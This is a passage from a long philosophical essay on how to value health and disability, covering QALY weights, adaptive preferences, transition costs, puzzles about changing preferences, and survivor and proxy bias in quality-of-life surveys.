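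The insurance argument is a good one about who should decide how to spend the money. But someone buying insurance would still want to know how bad each illness is, and patients are an obvious source of that information. Carlisle and colleagues conclude that scores should ideally come from the kind of people to whom researchers apply them. Using patients' scores would help patients with depression if the public underestimates how bad it is. But it could hurt patients waiting for a cure for severe mobility problems, because the cure would look about 8% less valuable on Bray and colleagues' figures. Patients' knowledge is also limited. Someone disabled from birth has never known full health in the sense the questionnaire intends, so she has to imagine it, just as the public has to imagine being disabled.

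Patients' scores also don't show how the patients adapted to their illness. Paul Menzel and colleagues, whom Jølstad discusses, would count the benefits of learning new skills but not those of denial or lowered expectations. Jølstad replies that even denial can reduce suffering, and that a poor but happy person is better off than a poor and miserable one. He accepts that some adaptation may be bad for a person overall. He proposes treating the ease of adapting as a feature of each illness, which would raise the priority of conditions such as depression and chronic pain that people rarely get used to.

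A reasonable compromise is to tell members of the public how patients rate a condition before asking them to value it. Taxpayers would still decide, but with better information. Until somebody builds a value set that way, NICE could run the calculation twice, once with each group's values, as Bray and colleagues suggest for their own questionnaire. It could then approve a drug that passes both times without settling whose values are right.

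The threshold matters as much as the scores, but it doesn't come from a survey of preferences. Ministers decided to raise NICE's threshold range to between £25,000 and £35,000, the first change in over two decades. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) presents the increase together with a trade deal that exempts British medicines from American tariffs for at least three years. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result of the increase.

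The United States has restricted the use of QALYs by law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule against denying treatment on the basis of measures that discount the value of extending disabled people's lives. That rule addresses only the second row of the first table, where the unfairness is most obvious. Germany also rejects cost per QALY as the sole basis for decisions, partly because of its constitution, as Rogowski and John explain.

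### Valuing what people can do

Daniel Hausman, who defends the evidential view of preferences, thinks that neither patients' nor the public's average answers should determine how health states are valued. As Rogowski and John describe his alternative, he distinguishes the private value of health, which depends on what a particular person cares about, from its public value. A keen mountaineer and a keen chess player, for example, lose different things when they can no longer walk. In his view, a government that doesn't take sides between ways of life should instead ask how far a condition narrows the range of worthwhile activities open to people in general. It should also consider how much suffering the condition causes, because it has a duty of compassion.

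Hausman proposes sorting health states into classes by how much suffering they involve and how much they limit activity. Groups of people would then discuss how serious each class is, rank the classes and give their reasons. If someone said that paraplegia rules out most jobs, a paraplegic accountant in the group could correct the mistake, which nobody does in a time trade-off interview.

This approach has clear advantages where adaptation is the problem. A person who has cheerfully given up on work still has fewer options than she might have, and a group could count that without claiming that she is secretly unhappy. But the group would have to decide which activities are worthwhile, which again raises the question of who draws up the list. It would also have to specify where the person lives, since a wheelchair user has many more options in a city with ramps and lifts than in the hills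 of rural Kenya. Rogowski and John note that researchers have yet to test the approach in case studies. And if NICE turned the group's verdict into a single score for paraplegia, raising that score would still strengthen the case for extending the lives of people with paraplegia and weaken the case for curing it.

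## Whether disabled people's own judgements can be discounted

The writer Rebecca Atkinson slowly lost her sight to a disease. When she considered a possible cure, she was inclined not to take it. Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, quotes her account of going blind as "a grand experiment that most don't get to try", in which her other senses grew as her sight faded. Atkinson concludes that a blind life is different from a sighted one but "not lesser".

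Many sighted people find this hard to believe. They suspect she has made the best of a misfortune and now mistakes it for something good. If they are right, the same doubt applies to much of what disabled people say about their own welfare, including their answers to life-satisfaction surveys.

### The fox, the widows and the writer

Suspicion of disabled people's own judgements goes back to Elster's discussion of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster objected that the preference changed without the fox being aware of it. A fox who admitted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-growing fruit would be acting sensibly.

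The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon retells Sen's best-known example, from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. There, 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. Sen argues that the widows reported less illness because women were used to eating less than men and had learned to expect poor health. A government that sent doctors to the people who complained most would have sent them to the men.

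Applied to Atkinson, the objection runs as follows:

1. People with limited options often come to prefer what they have because they can't have anything else.
2. A preference that forms in this way is poor evidence of welfare.
3. Atkinson came to value blindness because she was losing the option of seeing.
4. Therefore, her preference is poor evidence that blindness has left her no worse off.

The third premise is harder to establish than it looks, because Atkinson's attitude changed while she was going blind, which is also when she found out what blindness is like. The timing fits both explanations, so she may have been learning rather than consoling herself. The conclusion is also weaker than the belief of many sighted people that she is worse off. It removes a reason for thinking that she is no worse off, but showing that she *is* worse off requires another argument.

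### Does the objection assume its answer?

Nussbaum disagrees with Elster about what makes a change in preferences faulty. Most people give up their childhood dreams of becoming the world's best opera singer or basketball player, and we don't distrust the careers they want as adults. She also discusses educational videos that encouraged women to think about their options, and argues that we wouldn't call the result progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. In her view, a change in someone's preferences is a problem only when they come to prefer something they shouldn't. She decides what people should prefer using a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health, bodily integrity and emotional attachments.

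Barnes objects that anyone who calls Atkinson's preference adaptive in this sense must already assume that blindness is bad, which Atkinson denies. Begon describes similar circular reasoning in how Nussbaum arrives at the list. The list is supposed to come from discussion among people whose preferences are reliable, but their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on the list.

Elster's version avoids this problem, because one can ask how a preference formed without deciding whether blindness is bad. But it casts doubt on far too many preferences. Barnes points out that one could tell a gay man that he is happy being gay only because he has adapted to it, and that this keeps him from seeing the sad truth about his life. Most people would now find that claim absurd.

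Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, finds the comparison less persuasive, because a sceptic who sees nothing bad about being gay will not use the adaptation argument against gay people. She might reasonably believe, in private, that many disabled people have adapted to something bad, even if she could never persuade them. This may be so, but her belief then rests on her prior view that disability is bad, and adaptation only explains why disabled people disagree with her.

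### Worse in some ways, or worse overall

Barnes holds that disability is a mere difference, meaning that it makes someone different but does not inherently or automatically make them worse off (Barnes 2016, *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*). On the opposing bad-difference view, disability is deeply connected to significantly lower well-being, and this connection goes beyond the effects of stigma and social barriers.

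The argument that disability is a mere difference depends on distinguishing local from overall quality of life. Blindness makes Atkinson's life worse in some respects, since she can't see a friend's face, but it may improve her life in others, so it needn't make her life worse overall. Barnes compares this with being gay. Gay people face stigma and can't have children in the traditional way, but many enjoy being gay and think their lives are better for it.

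The comparison has limits. A kinder society would remove most of what makes life hard for gay people, but Atkinson still couldn't see her friend's face. Barnes can accept this, because she allows that disability may do some local harm even in ideal social conditions. She denies that anyone can infer the overall effect from the local one.

Critics often attribute to Barnes a more extreme view than she holds. In an interview with Singer in *New Podcast Release*, she said that she regrets the word "mere", because a substantial disability is one of the most significant things in a person's life. She compared it to having children, which can be wonderful or ruin your life, depending on your circumstances. She also accepted that deafness was bad for Beethoven and that disability "just harms" some people.

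Crawley (2022), in *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, argues that Barnes has attacked a weak version of the opposing view, the claim that disability automatically makes people worse off. Barnes's opponents can instead say that a person is *likely* to be worse off with a disability than without one, all things considered, even in a society that doesn't discriminate. Atkinson's experience can't refute that, just as a healthy ninety-year-old smoker doesn't refute the claim that smoking is dangerous.

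In the interview, though, Barnes does deny something close to Crawley's version. She says that disability lacks the robust connection with lower well-being that loneliness and despair have. That is partly an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the panel surveys, life satisfaction fell at the onset of disability and on average only partly recovered, but these surveys took place in societies that discriminate against disabled people, which may explain some of the fall. Barker and Wilson (2018), in *Well-being, Disability, and Choosing Children*, cite a study of people with spinal cord injuries in which life satisfaction had no significant association with the extent of paralysis, though a sceptic will attribute that to adaptation.

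Barnes also argues from history. People dismissed what gay people, and later transgender people, said about their own lives, and this often led to seriously harmful errors. She concludes that one needs very good reasons, and more than a feeling that blindness must be awful, to say that the disability rights movement is systematically wrong about disability. Marsh agrees that this history should make people more willing to listen, but wonders how far the argument extends. Suppose some hermits say that having no desire for other people's company is just another way of being different. Many people would think the hermits are missing something important, even if they couldn't prove it, and the hermits could reply that the majority has been wrong about minorities before.

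### Three things a disabled person might say

Marsh's most useful contribution is to separate three statements that people tend to run together:

- I value being disabled and wouldn't wish it away.
- My disability doesn't make me worse off, or wouldn't in a just society.
- Disabled people in general are no worse off than other people, or wouldn't be in a just society.

A disabled person's own experience is excellent evidence of whether they like being disabled. Marsh imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who says she likes being deaf. Anita is in a far better position to know this than a stranger who imagines that her life is a nightmare.

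The second statement compares her life with one she hasn't lived. If Anita has always been deaf, she doesn't know what hearing is like. Marsh admits to the same difficulty. He is confident that he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but doubts that he really knows this. A hearing person who is sure that he would be less happy if he had been born deaf has no better basis for his comparison than Anita has for hers.

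Atkinson's judgement is more reliable because she has been both sighted and blind, but she can only compare her blind life with her earlier sighted one. She doesn't know how her life would be going now if she had kept her sight.

The third statement is the hardest to support from experience, partly because disabled people disagree. Eric Steinhart, who has osteoarthritis and depression, says his disabilities would not be good in any sense even if all stigma disappeared. Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes about life with fragile bones, says her disorder isn't good, no matter how much wisdom and love have come out of it. Marsh points out that if even 5% or 10% of disabled people strongly dislike the physical effects of their disabilities, this could lower the group's average well-being.

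This disagreement makes it harder for anyone to speak on behalf of all disabled people, but it makes each person's testimony more informative. Suppose that, of 100 people whom blindness has left no worse off, 90 would say so. If adaptation is so powerful that 80 out of 100 people whom blindness has left worse off would also say they were no worse off, then the statement is almost no evidence that the speaker is right. If only 30 would, it triples the odds. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they probably differ between conditions. But Steinhart and Dollar show that people don't automatically come to like what they can't change.

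Marsh has two further reasons for trusting disabled people more. One is that everybody adapts. Over the past century, people have become richer, better educated and longer-lived, but they aren't clearly much happier, which suggests that we get used to good things as well as bad ones. Someone who thinks that adaptation has distorted Atkinson's judgement should wonder whether it has also distorted their judgement of their own life. The other reason is moral risk, since a sceptic who is wrong has insulted people and caused them pain for no reason. That is a good argument for listening carefully before contradicting someone, but it doesn't make what the person says more likely to be true.

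### Content with less than one is owed

Marsh also mentions the opposite risk, that an overly positive view of disability could leave disabled people with fewer resources. Begon shows how to avoid this without accusing anyone of self-deception. She distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires.

A widow in Bengal might have preferred to go hungry so that her children could eat. The philosopher Serene Khader has argued that such a preference can be rational. The widow may care more about her children than about herself, or she may expect them to look after her later. It would still be outrageous to give her less medical care because she didn't complain.

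Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, gives the modern example of a disabled student who decides against university because the universities she could attend are inaccessible and unwelcoming. She has judged her own interests well and would be pleased if a university became accessible. Her decision is not evidence that the universities have treated her fairly.

A deaf person might come to prefer a life without music because of influences they would reject if they knew about them. That preference may be a poor guide to their interests, but Begon sees no injustice as long as they can enjoy other kinds of art.

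So one can accept everything Atkinson says about her own life and still think the government may owe her accessible trains and websites. Her contentment also wouldn't justify closing an eye clinic that other people want to use. Health services could easily make that mistake if they relied on patients' scores, since a high score makes a cure look less valuable.

### When a preference is bad to acquire but good to satisfy

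The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo makes a different distinction, between acquiring a preference and satisfying it. Suppose a girl grows up in a village without a school and learns to want nothing except a home and children. Acquiring that preference may have been bad for her, because it led her away from lives that would have gone better. But she is now sixty and has grandchildren, and having what she wants is a large part of what makes her life good. Persuading her to long for a medical career she can no longer have would only make her miserable.

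This is why calling a preference adaptive doesn't settle what to do about it. The grandmother's village should build a school for her granddaughters, but nobody needs to talk her out of her contentment. Similarly, someone could think going blind was bad for Atkinson and still think she is now better off living as she likes than grieving for her sight.

Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that adaptation is irrelevant. Suppose two women don't want to learn to read. One never had the chance, while the other grew up next to a good school and was never interested. If reading would improve the first woman's life, it would presumably improve the second's too, although only the first has adapted to anything. And if the second woman is right that she is missing nothing, the first may be right too, because the answer for both depends on whether reading is good for them.

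This seems correct about welfare itself, but the origin of a preference may still affect how much evidence it provides. If the first woman would have ended up indifferent to reading however good it was for her, her indifference is no evidence about how good reading is for her. The second woman's indifference provides a little more evidence, because she could have gone to the school. On the evidential view, then, adaptation can make a preference less informative, but it can't show that what a person prefers is bad for her.

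### The cost of changing

Atkinson's reluctance to be cured doesn't prove that blindness isn't worse for her, though it may seem to be the strongest evidence, because she would be turning down the alternative. She might be reluctant because the change itself would be hard, just as someone can sensibly refuse to move to a slightly better house because moving is so unpleasant.

Philosophers use the term "transition costs" for the burdens of becoming disabled or ceasing to be disabled. Ness and Barclay (2023), in *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter*, explain that these costs arise when someone gains or loses a trait that affects large parts of their life. Hearing is such a trait, unlike having a thumb that bends back at a right angle. A person who becomes deaf as an adult may have to change careers, give up hobbies and learn a sign language that her partner and friends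 don't know.

These costs last for some time, even if deafness has benefits that eventually make up for them. At first, people think mostly about what they have lost. Many of the benefits depend on skills, such as signing or reading braille, that take a long time to learn. The brain also needs time to adjust. In blind people, areas that used to process vision can begin to process touch and sound.

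In a study that Ness and Barclay cite, researchers interviewed 17 people over four and a half years about their adjustment to spinal cord injury. Five reported a consistently high quality of life, six coped well after struggling at first, two had an unstable quality of life, and four had a consistently low one. The first seven months were generally the hardest. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but the study shows that adjustment can be slow and that some people don't manage it.

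Barnes uses transition costs to answer the common objection that if disability were a mere difference, causing it wouldn't be wrong. She can reply that blinding a sighted person would interfere with his life without his consent and put him through a terrible few years, even if his life was just as good in the end. Kahane and Savulescu, in *Disability and mere difference*, don't think such replies explain why causing disability is wrong. Andrić and Wündisch also argue, in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*, that Barnes fails to defeat the objection. Transition costs do seem harder to appeal to in the case of a newborn, who has no career or hobbies to lose.

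Ness and Barclay add that the burden of adjusting also counts against *removing* a disability. Suppose sight would make a blind woman's life better by 1 point a year, but adjusting to it would take away 15 points in total. The cure would leave her 5 points worse off if she has ten years left to live, and 25 points better off if she has forty. An older woman who refuses the cure may therefore be making a good decision even if sighted life is better, and her refusal would show only that the change isn't worth it for her.

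A disabled person might refuse a cure for reasons that have little to do with their welfare. Ness and Barclay argue that people stay committed to projects and communities even when something else would be better for them. A deaf man might turn down a cure out of loyalty to the Deaf community, much as Jill drank water because she had promised her husband. Atkinson's testimony that blind life itself is not lesser is more direct evidence about welfare than a refusal would be.

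### Married or unmarried

So far, the dispute has been about whether a blind person's preferences are good evidence. Preference-satisfaction theories have a deeper problem, because it may be unclear which of a person's preferences should count.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will prefer being unmarried, and if she stays unmarried, she will prefer being married. Suppose that the strength of her preferences would be as follows:

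| | Score for being married | Score for being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences she will have if she marries | 4 | 6 |
| Preferences she will have if she doesn't | 7 | 3 |

Judging each outcome by the preferences she will have in it seems reasonable, since she will live with the result, but it implies that each choice is worse for her than the other, which is impossible. If she marries, she will be 2 points worse off than if she had stayed single, and if she stays single, she will be 4 points worse off than if she had married.

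With disability, the pattern is usually the reverse. Take a woman who adapts well to blindness, and leave out transition costs:

| | Score for being sighted | Score for being blind |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences she has when sighted | 8 | 3 |
| Preferences she has when blind | 5 | 7 |

If she goes blind, her new preferences imply that she is 2 points better off. If doctors later cure her, her restored preferences imply that she is another 5 points better off. In total she gains 7 points, even though she ends up where she started. Judging each change by the preferences she had before it doesn't solve the problem, because she then loses 5 points by going blind and another 2 by being cured.

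The puzzle arises even if she is well-informed and honest with herself throughout. Any theory that equates her welfare with getting what she prefers has to specify which preferences count.

### Ways out

One answer is to score each outcome by the preferences the person would have in it, then compare the scores. Being sighted then gets 8 and being blind gets 7, so sight is slightly better. Marrying gets 4 and staying single gets 3, so she should marry. But this assumes that a point means the same thing before and after her preferences change.

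Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sets up such a scale and shows a problem with it. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, come to love banking and grow rich. The outcome Paul considers best scores 1, and the one he considers worst scores 0. To score his present life, we find the gamble between those two outcomes that he would consider equally good. If it is an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, his present life scores 0.8.

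As an artist, Paul rates being a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would think it the best possible life and rate it 1. Since 1 is more than 0.8, the method implies that business school would improve his welfare. The idea horrifies Paul, because he doesn't want to become someone with no interest in art. The method gives this no weight and favours whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

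Judging Paul's welfare by his present preferences respects his wish to remain an artist. But if he becomes a banker, we would have to count him as badly off for the rest of his life, according to values he no longer has. It would be just as strange to tell a contented blind woman of seventy that her life is bad because she dreaded blindness at twenty.

Averaging a person's preferences over a lifetime doesn't work well either. If Paul had an artist's preferences for 30 years and a banker's for the last 10, the average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him now, though he sees no point in them.

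One could also ignore preferences that changed for bad reasons. Voorhoeve suggests that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's later view of her welfare. Coercion and oppression are fairly clear cases. But the blind woman's case requires deciding whether blindness is unduly limiting, which is what Barnes and her critics disagree about.

Voorhoeve suggests a public standard of welfare, a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise as important. It would include health, leisure and wealth, and broader goods such as developing one's abilities, succeeding in one's main projects and living as one wants with family and friends. Because the list stays the same when a person's preferences change, blindness is assessed in the same way before and after the change. The usual objection is that a single list can't respect everyone's own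 view of their welfare. Voorhoeve replies that preference theories can't do so either, as Paul's case shows.

That is a good reason for a government to use such a list when it distributes resources, but the list leaves a lot undecided. If sight counts as part of health, the blind woman loses something, and how much depends on the weight given to health. If she still has her work and her friends, her blindness may hardly affect the broader goods. The list doesn't fully avoid Bykvist's problem either. Someone who will want whichever kind of family life she doesn't have can't achieve "living as one wants with family and friends".

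It may be better to admit that some outcomes have no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's method, which discards only choices based on mistakes, would keep both of the blind woman's sets of preferences and leave the question open. A doctor doesn't need to settle it. Consent is enough to decide that she should protect a sighted patient's eyes, because he wants to keep his sight, and that she shouldn't force a cure on a blind patient who is happy as she is.

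### Evidence that doesn't assume the answer

There are sometimes good reasons to distrust what people say about their own welfare. Those reasons have to rest on evidence that both sides could accept without first agreeing on whether disability is bad.

The simplest kind of mistake is a factual one. The fox believes that the grapes are sour, and somebody could check by tasting one. Sen's widows said that their health was fine, but a doctor could find that many of them were malnourished. Atkinson makes no comparable mistake. She doesn't deny that she is blind, and no medical test could show that a blind life is lesser.

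Barnes suggests looking for a mismatch between a preference and the rest of a person's life. If a woman says she wants to stay with a violent husband but is constantly anxious and afraid, others have a reason to doubt that staying is good for her. Begon objects that this test would miss women who have calmly accepted more ordinary forms of sexism. It could also raise false alarms, because people often feel stress and fear about things they are right to want. So a mismatch is a reason to ask more questions, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the preference is good for the person.

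Begon prefers a test from the philosopher Ben Colburn, which asks whether a preference depends on an influence that has to stay hidden. For example, a woman may believe that she lost interest in science, when in fact a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She doesn't share his opinion of women, so once she discovers what happened, she can't accept it as a reason for her choice. She may find other good reasons for the choice, or she may regret it. The same test for Atkinson would be to ask whether she would still value blindness if she became convinced that she had started to do so as a way of coping. If she would, and could say why, the origin of her preference wouldn't matter much. But the test can't detect a preference that fits perfectly with everything else a person has learned to believe. Begon's example is a disabled person who has accepted so completely that university is "not for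 people like them" that no explanation of where this belief came from would change their mind.

For preferences like that, how people respond to a real alternative is more informative. If an accessible university opens nearby and the people who said they didn't want to go start to enrol, their earlier answers were a poor guide. If they try it and leave, those answers look more reliable. Responses to a cure for blindness would be harder to interpret, because people might refuse it only because adjusting would be difficult. The most informative answers would come from people who had been blind for years, regained their sight and had time to get used to it. Even they might disagree, but nobody could say they were playing down the value of sight because they couldn't have it.

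## Survivors of severe injury and the people no survey reaches

*Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) reports a survey of emergency staff at three trauma centres. Only 18% imagined that they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were glad to be alive. The staff's pessimism could affect their patients, since 41% of the staff thought that efforts to resuscitate people with these injuries were too aggressive.

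On the evidential view, the injured people's answers should count for more, because they know what the life is like. But only people who were still alive could answer. If those who found life unbearable tended to die first, the 92% figure is too high. This would be selection bias, an error caused by differences between the people who answer and the people the question is about.

### Who was left to ask

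Gerhart and Corbet (1995), in *Uninformed Consent*, trace the 92% to a survey by Whiteneck and colleagues of 216 people with injuries high in the neck, which paralyse the arms and legs. Many needed a ventilator to breathe. The 1994 article gives the comparison group as 128 people, perhaps because it included only some of the 216. Gerhart and Corbet don't mention how many people with such injuries had died before the survey.

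They also cite an English study that accounts for every patient. Gardner, Theocleous and colleagues (1985), in *Ventilation or dignified death for patients with high tetraplegia*, reviewed all 37 people who had needed a ventilator at a spinal injuries centre in Southport between 1968 and 1984. Sixteen had died, half of them while still on the ventilator. All 21 survivors agreed to an interview. Thirteen were glad to be alive, seven were undecided and one was not glad. Eighteen would want a ventilator again if they needed one temporarily.

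Gerhart and Corbet describe this study as a survey of 37 survivors, 86% of whom would choose ventilation again. The percentage is correct, but it represents 18 of 21 people. The other 16 were dead, which Gerhart and Corbet don't mention. None of the survivors had gone home on a ventilator, so they were better off than the study's title might suggest. The study also couldn't include anyone whose doctors had decided against ventilation.

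Gardner and colleagues also asked relatives whether the patient would have been better off if doctors had let them die. Relatives said yes for six of the 16 dead patients and four of the 21 living ones. Counting relatives' answers for the dead raises the share of patients with a negative verdict from 1 in 21 (5%) to 7 in 37 (19%). But relatives gave that verdict on four living patients, when only one living patient was not glad to be alive. If they overstated the number among the dead by the same ratio, the true number would be one or two rather than six. Four of those six relatives had also lost someone who never came off the ventilator, so they were judging a painful death in hospital rather than a life with paralysis.

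Later studies have found similar gladness among people who had survived longer. In *Follow-up study of individuals with high tetraplegia (C1-C4)* (1999), 95% of 82 people were glad to be alive, but the study included only people who had lived at least 14 years after their injury.

The losses are greater in research on locked-in syndrome, which leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to move only their eyes. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) cites a death rate of 87% within four months when the cause is a stroke or similar event. The researchers sent questionnaires to 197 patients in France in 2007 and got 67 back. Six years later, 39 of the 67 replied again. Of the 30 people who rated their quality of life both times, 21 gave a rating that was stable or higher. The researchers take this to suggest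 that life with the syndrome is worth living. That may well be true for those 21, but most of the people missing from the second survey were alive and didn't reply, for unknown reasons. Only two of the 67 had died.

People can also be happy without wanting doctors to prolong their lives. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes another survey, of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, in which 72% said they were happy but 58% would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped.

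### How much the dead could change the answer

Suppose 100 people have a severe injury and 20 of them judge their life not worth continuing. Before the survey, 15 of those 20 die, and so do 5 of the other 80. The survey then reaches the 80 survivors, and 5 of them, about 6%, say their life is not worth continuing. The share among the original 100 was 20%.

The number of deaths doesn't cause this error by itself. What matters is whether people with one opinion are likelier to die than people with the other. Here are four ways in which 20 of the 100 could die:

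| Deaths among the 20 who judge life not worth continuing | Deaths among the other 80 | Share of survivors who judge life not worth continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| 8 | 12 | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| 4 | 16 | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 0 | 20 | 20 of 80 (25%) |

In the third row, a fifth of each group dies, so deaths are unrelated to the judgement and the survey result is correct. In the last row the bias reverses, which might happen if the happier patients were older or took more risks. People who are alive but don't answer affect the result in the same way as people who have died. For example, a survey that recruits through a hospital clinic may miss people who are doing well and have stopped coming.

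The evidence on spinal injuries suggests that the bias makes survivors look too content. *Mortality after spinal cord injury* (1997) followed up 330 people who had described their lives in 1985. By 1996, 52 had died, and low satisfaction was among the strongest predictors of death. Poor health may have caused both the dissatisfaction and the deaths, but either way, a survey in 1996 would have missed the people who died.

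Still, selection can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the 92% and the 18%. The effect of selection on the odds is simple:

odds of being glad among those who answer = true odds × how many times likelier glad people are to survive and answer

If the emergency staff were right that only 18% would be glad, the true odds would be 18 to 82. For the survey to find odds of 92 to 8, glad people would have to be about 52 times as likely as the others to survive and answer. In the first row of the table, which is an extreme case, they are less than four times as likely. Even with that much bias, about 75% of the injured would be glad, so the staff were probably far too pessimistic.

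### What survivors know

A newly paralysed patient who asks to die has had little chance to learn what her life would be like. Gardner and colleagues write that soon after going on a ventilator, some patients did ask to die, and that all of them later said they were glad to be alive. This report describes their general experience rather than a count, and it is slightly at odds with the one survivor who wasn't glad. But it fits the panel evidence that life satisfaction partly recovers after the onset of disability.

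Even people with long experience of an injury may state a preference without knowing what support they could get. Larry McAfee, who had lived with quadriplegia for years, won a court case in Georgia that gave him the right to die. According to Gerhart and Corbet, he then received so many ideas and offers of help from other disabled people and the wider community that he decided not to use that right.

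In *The Option Value of Life*, the philosopher Susanne Burri (2019) gives a reason to wait even when the outlook is poor. Death is irreversible, and someone who stays alive can see how things go and decide again. Burri borrows the idea from investment analysis, where a firm may keep an unpromising mine open because closing it would be permanent and the price of copper might rise.

Take a patient who is deciding whether to accept a ventilator. She has a 30% chance of a life that would be worth 10 to her and a 70% chance of one that would be worth −6, while dying now counts as 0. The ventilator looks like a bad choice:

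0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.2

But suppose that a year would show her which life she has, and that she could then ask her doctors to withdraw the treatment. If a bad year costs her 1, the sum changes:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−1) = 2.3

She should accept the ventilator, although the odds are still against her. The argument depends on her being able to stop later, so Burri also treats it as a reason to make assisted dying available. It would be weaker in Poland. When Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 people there who were locked in by motor neurone disease, for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, patients had no legal way to discontinue invasive ventilation. The argument also fails if the waiting itself would be terrible enough.

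Survivors' answers can be well informed but unrepresentative. A patient deciding about treatment needs to know that these answers are good evidence that someone with the same injury can find life worth living, but poor evidence of what proportion of injured people will.

### After a suicide attempt

People often make a similar argument about suicide, that those who survive an attempt are glad they did, so those who died would have been glad too. The evidence that survivors are glad is mixed. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques, Brown and colleagues, 2005) reports on 393 people who completed assessments soon after a hospital admission in Philadelphia. About 36% were glad to be alive, 43% were ambivalent and 22% wished they had died.

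Over the next five to ten years, 20 of the 393 died by suicide. They were 8 of the 85 people who had wished they had died (9%) and 12 of the other 308 (4%). The first group was at higher risk, but too few people died to change the results of a later survey much. If everyone else had survived and answered the same question in the same way, the share who wished they had died would have fallen from 21.6% to 20.6%.

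The more serious omission is people who died at their first attempt. Unlike earlier research, a Mayo Clinic study counted these people, and it found a risk of suicide nearly 60% higher than previous estimates (Social Work Today, *Suicide Attempt A Stronger Predictor of Completed Suicide Than Previously Thought*, 2016). People who died at their first attempt may also have differed from survivors in other ways. *Risk Factors for First-Attempt Suicide Fatalities* (Nicolau-Subires, Irigoyen-Otiñano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the possibility that people who die at a first attempt differ from those who die after earlier, non-fatal ones.

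Jason Doctor writes in *Ending Suffering by Ending Persons* that the vast majority of people who attempt suicide rapidly change their minds. His evidence is a study of 515 people whom others had stopped from making an attempt. Over 90% of them did not go on to die by suicide or violence. However, someone can stay alive without being glad of it, and the study provides no direct evidence about people whom nobody stopped.

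We can't know what those who died would have come to think, and it would be wrong to assume that they had a settled wish to die, since many survivors are ambivalent within days. Prevention doesn't depend on resolving this. Henriques and colleagues point out that a wish to have died can change with treatment such as cognitive therapy, and a person who gets help can still reconsider everything else later.

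### Answers on someone else's behalf

When people can't speak for themselves, researchers usually ask a proxy, such as a parent or carer. They can ask for the proxy's own opinion of the person's quality of life, or for the answer the proxy thinks the person would give. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) examine this distinction in dementia research in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*. Researchers can test how well proxies do only with people who can answer for themselves.

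Proxies, who answer on another person's behalf, tend to underestimate that person's wellbeing. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* compared how 63 residents of aged-care homes and their family members rated the residents' quality of life. The residents gave higher ratings, whichever way the researchers put the question. *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* found the same pattern with family members and carers. In Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues' study, carers overestimated how depressed the locked-in patients were, though the carers' lower ratings of quality of life could have been due to chance.

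A proxy's scores can be consistently too high or too low and still be useful for comparisons. In an Irish sample, *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults* found a correlation of 0.80 between the scores of adults with an intellectual disability and those of people who knew them. But the correlation would be 1 even if every proxy's score were exactly two points too low. Proxies may also care about different things from the people they speak for. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* found the greatest disagreement over independence, which younger adults often felt their carers restricted.

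Predicting a patient's treatment decision is hard. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies in which relatives guessed what care a patient would want, and the median agreement was 71%. That is a weak result when most patients want the same thing. In the severe-pain scenario from Skolarus and colleagues' survey, a relative who assumed that everyone refuses would have been right about 73% of the time.

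Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand helped in one 1994 study in that review, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such conversations mainly made relatives less likely to admit that they didn't know. Some researchers have proposed using algorithms to predict a patient's wishes instead. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea, though many wanted to make the final decision and some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a better prediction of the patient's preferences would not have helped them.

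### What weighting can repair

Researchers usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting the answers. If 10 of 40 people with severe injuries and 45 of 60 with milder ones answer a survey, researchers can count each severely injured person's answer four times and each other answer one and a third times. This works if the ten severely injured people who answered resemble the thirty who didn't.

For *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury*, Dixon, Derrett and colleagues (2023) interviewed 118 New Zealanders six months after a spinal injury and 63 of them again after ten years, when 78% were satisfied with their lives. People with the most severe injuries were less satisfied and made up a smaller share of the sample by then. But weighting the answers to match the original mix of severity only lowers the 78% to 77%.

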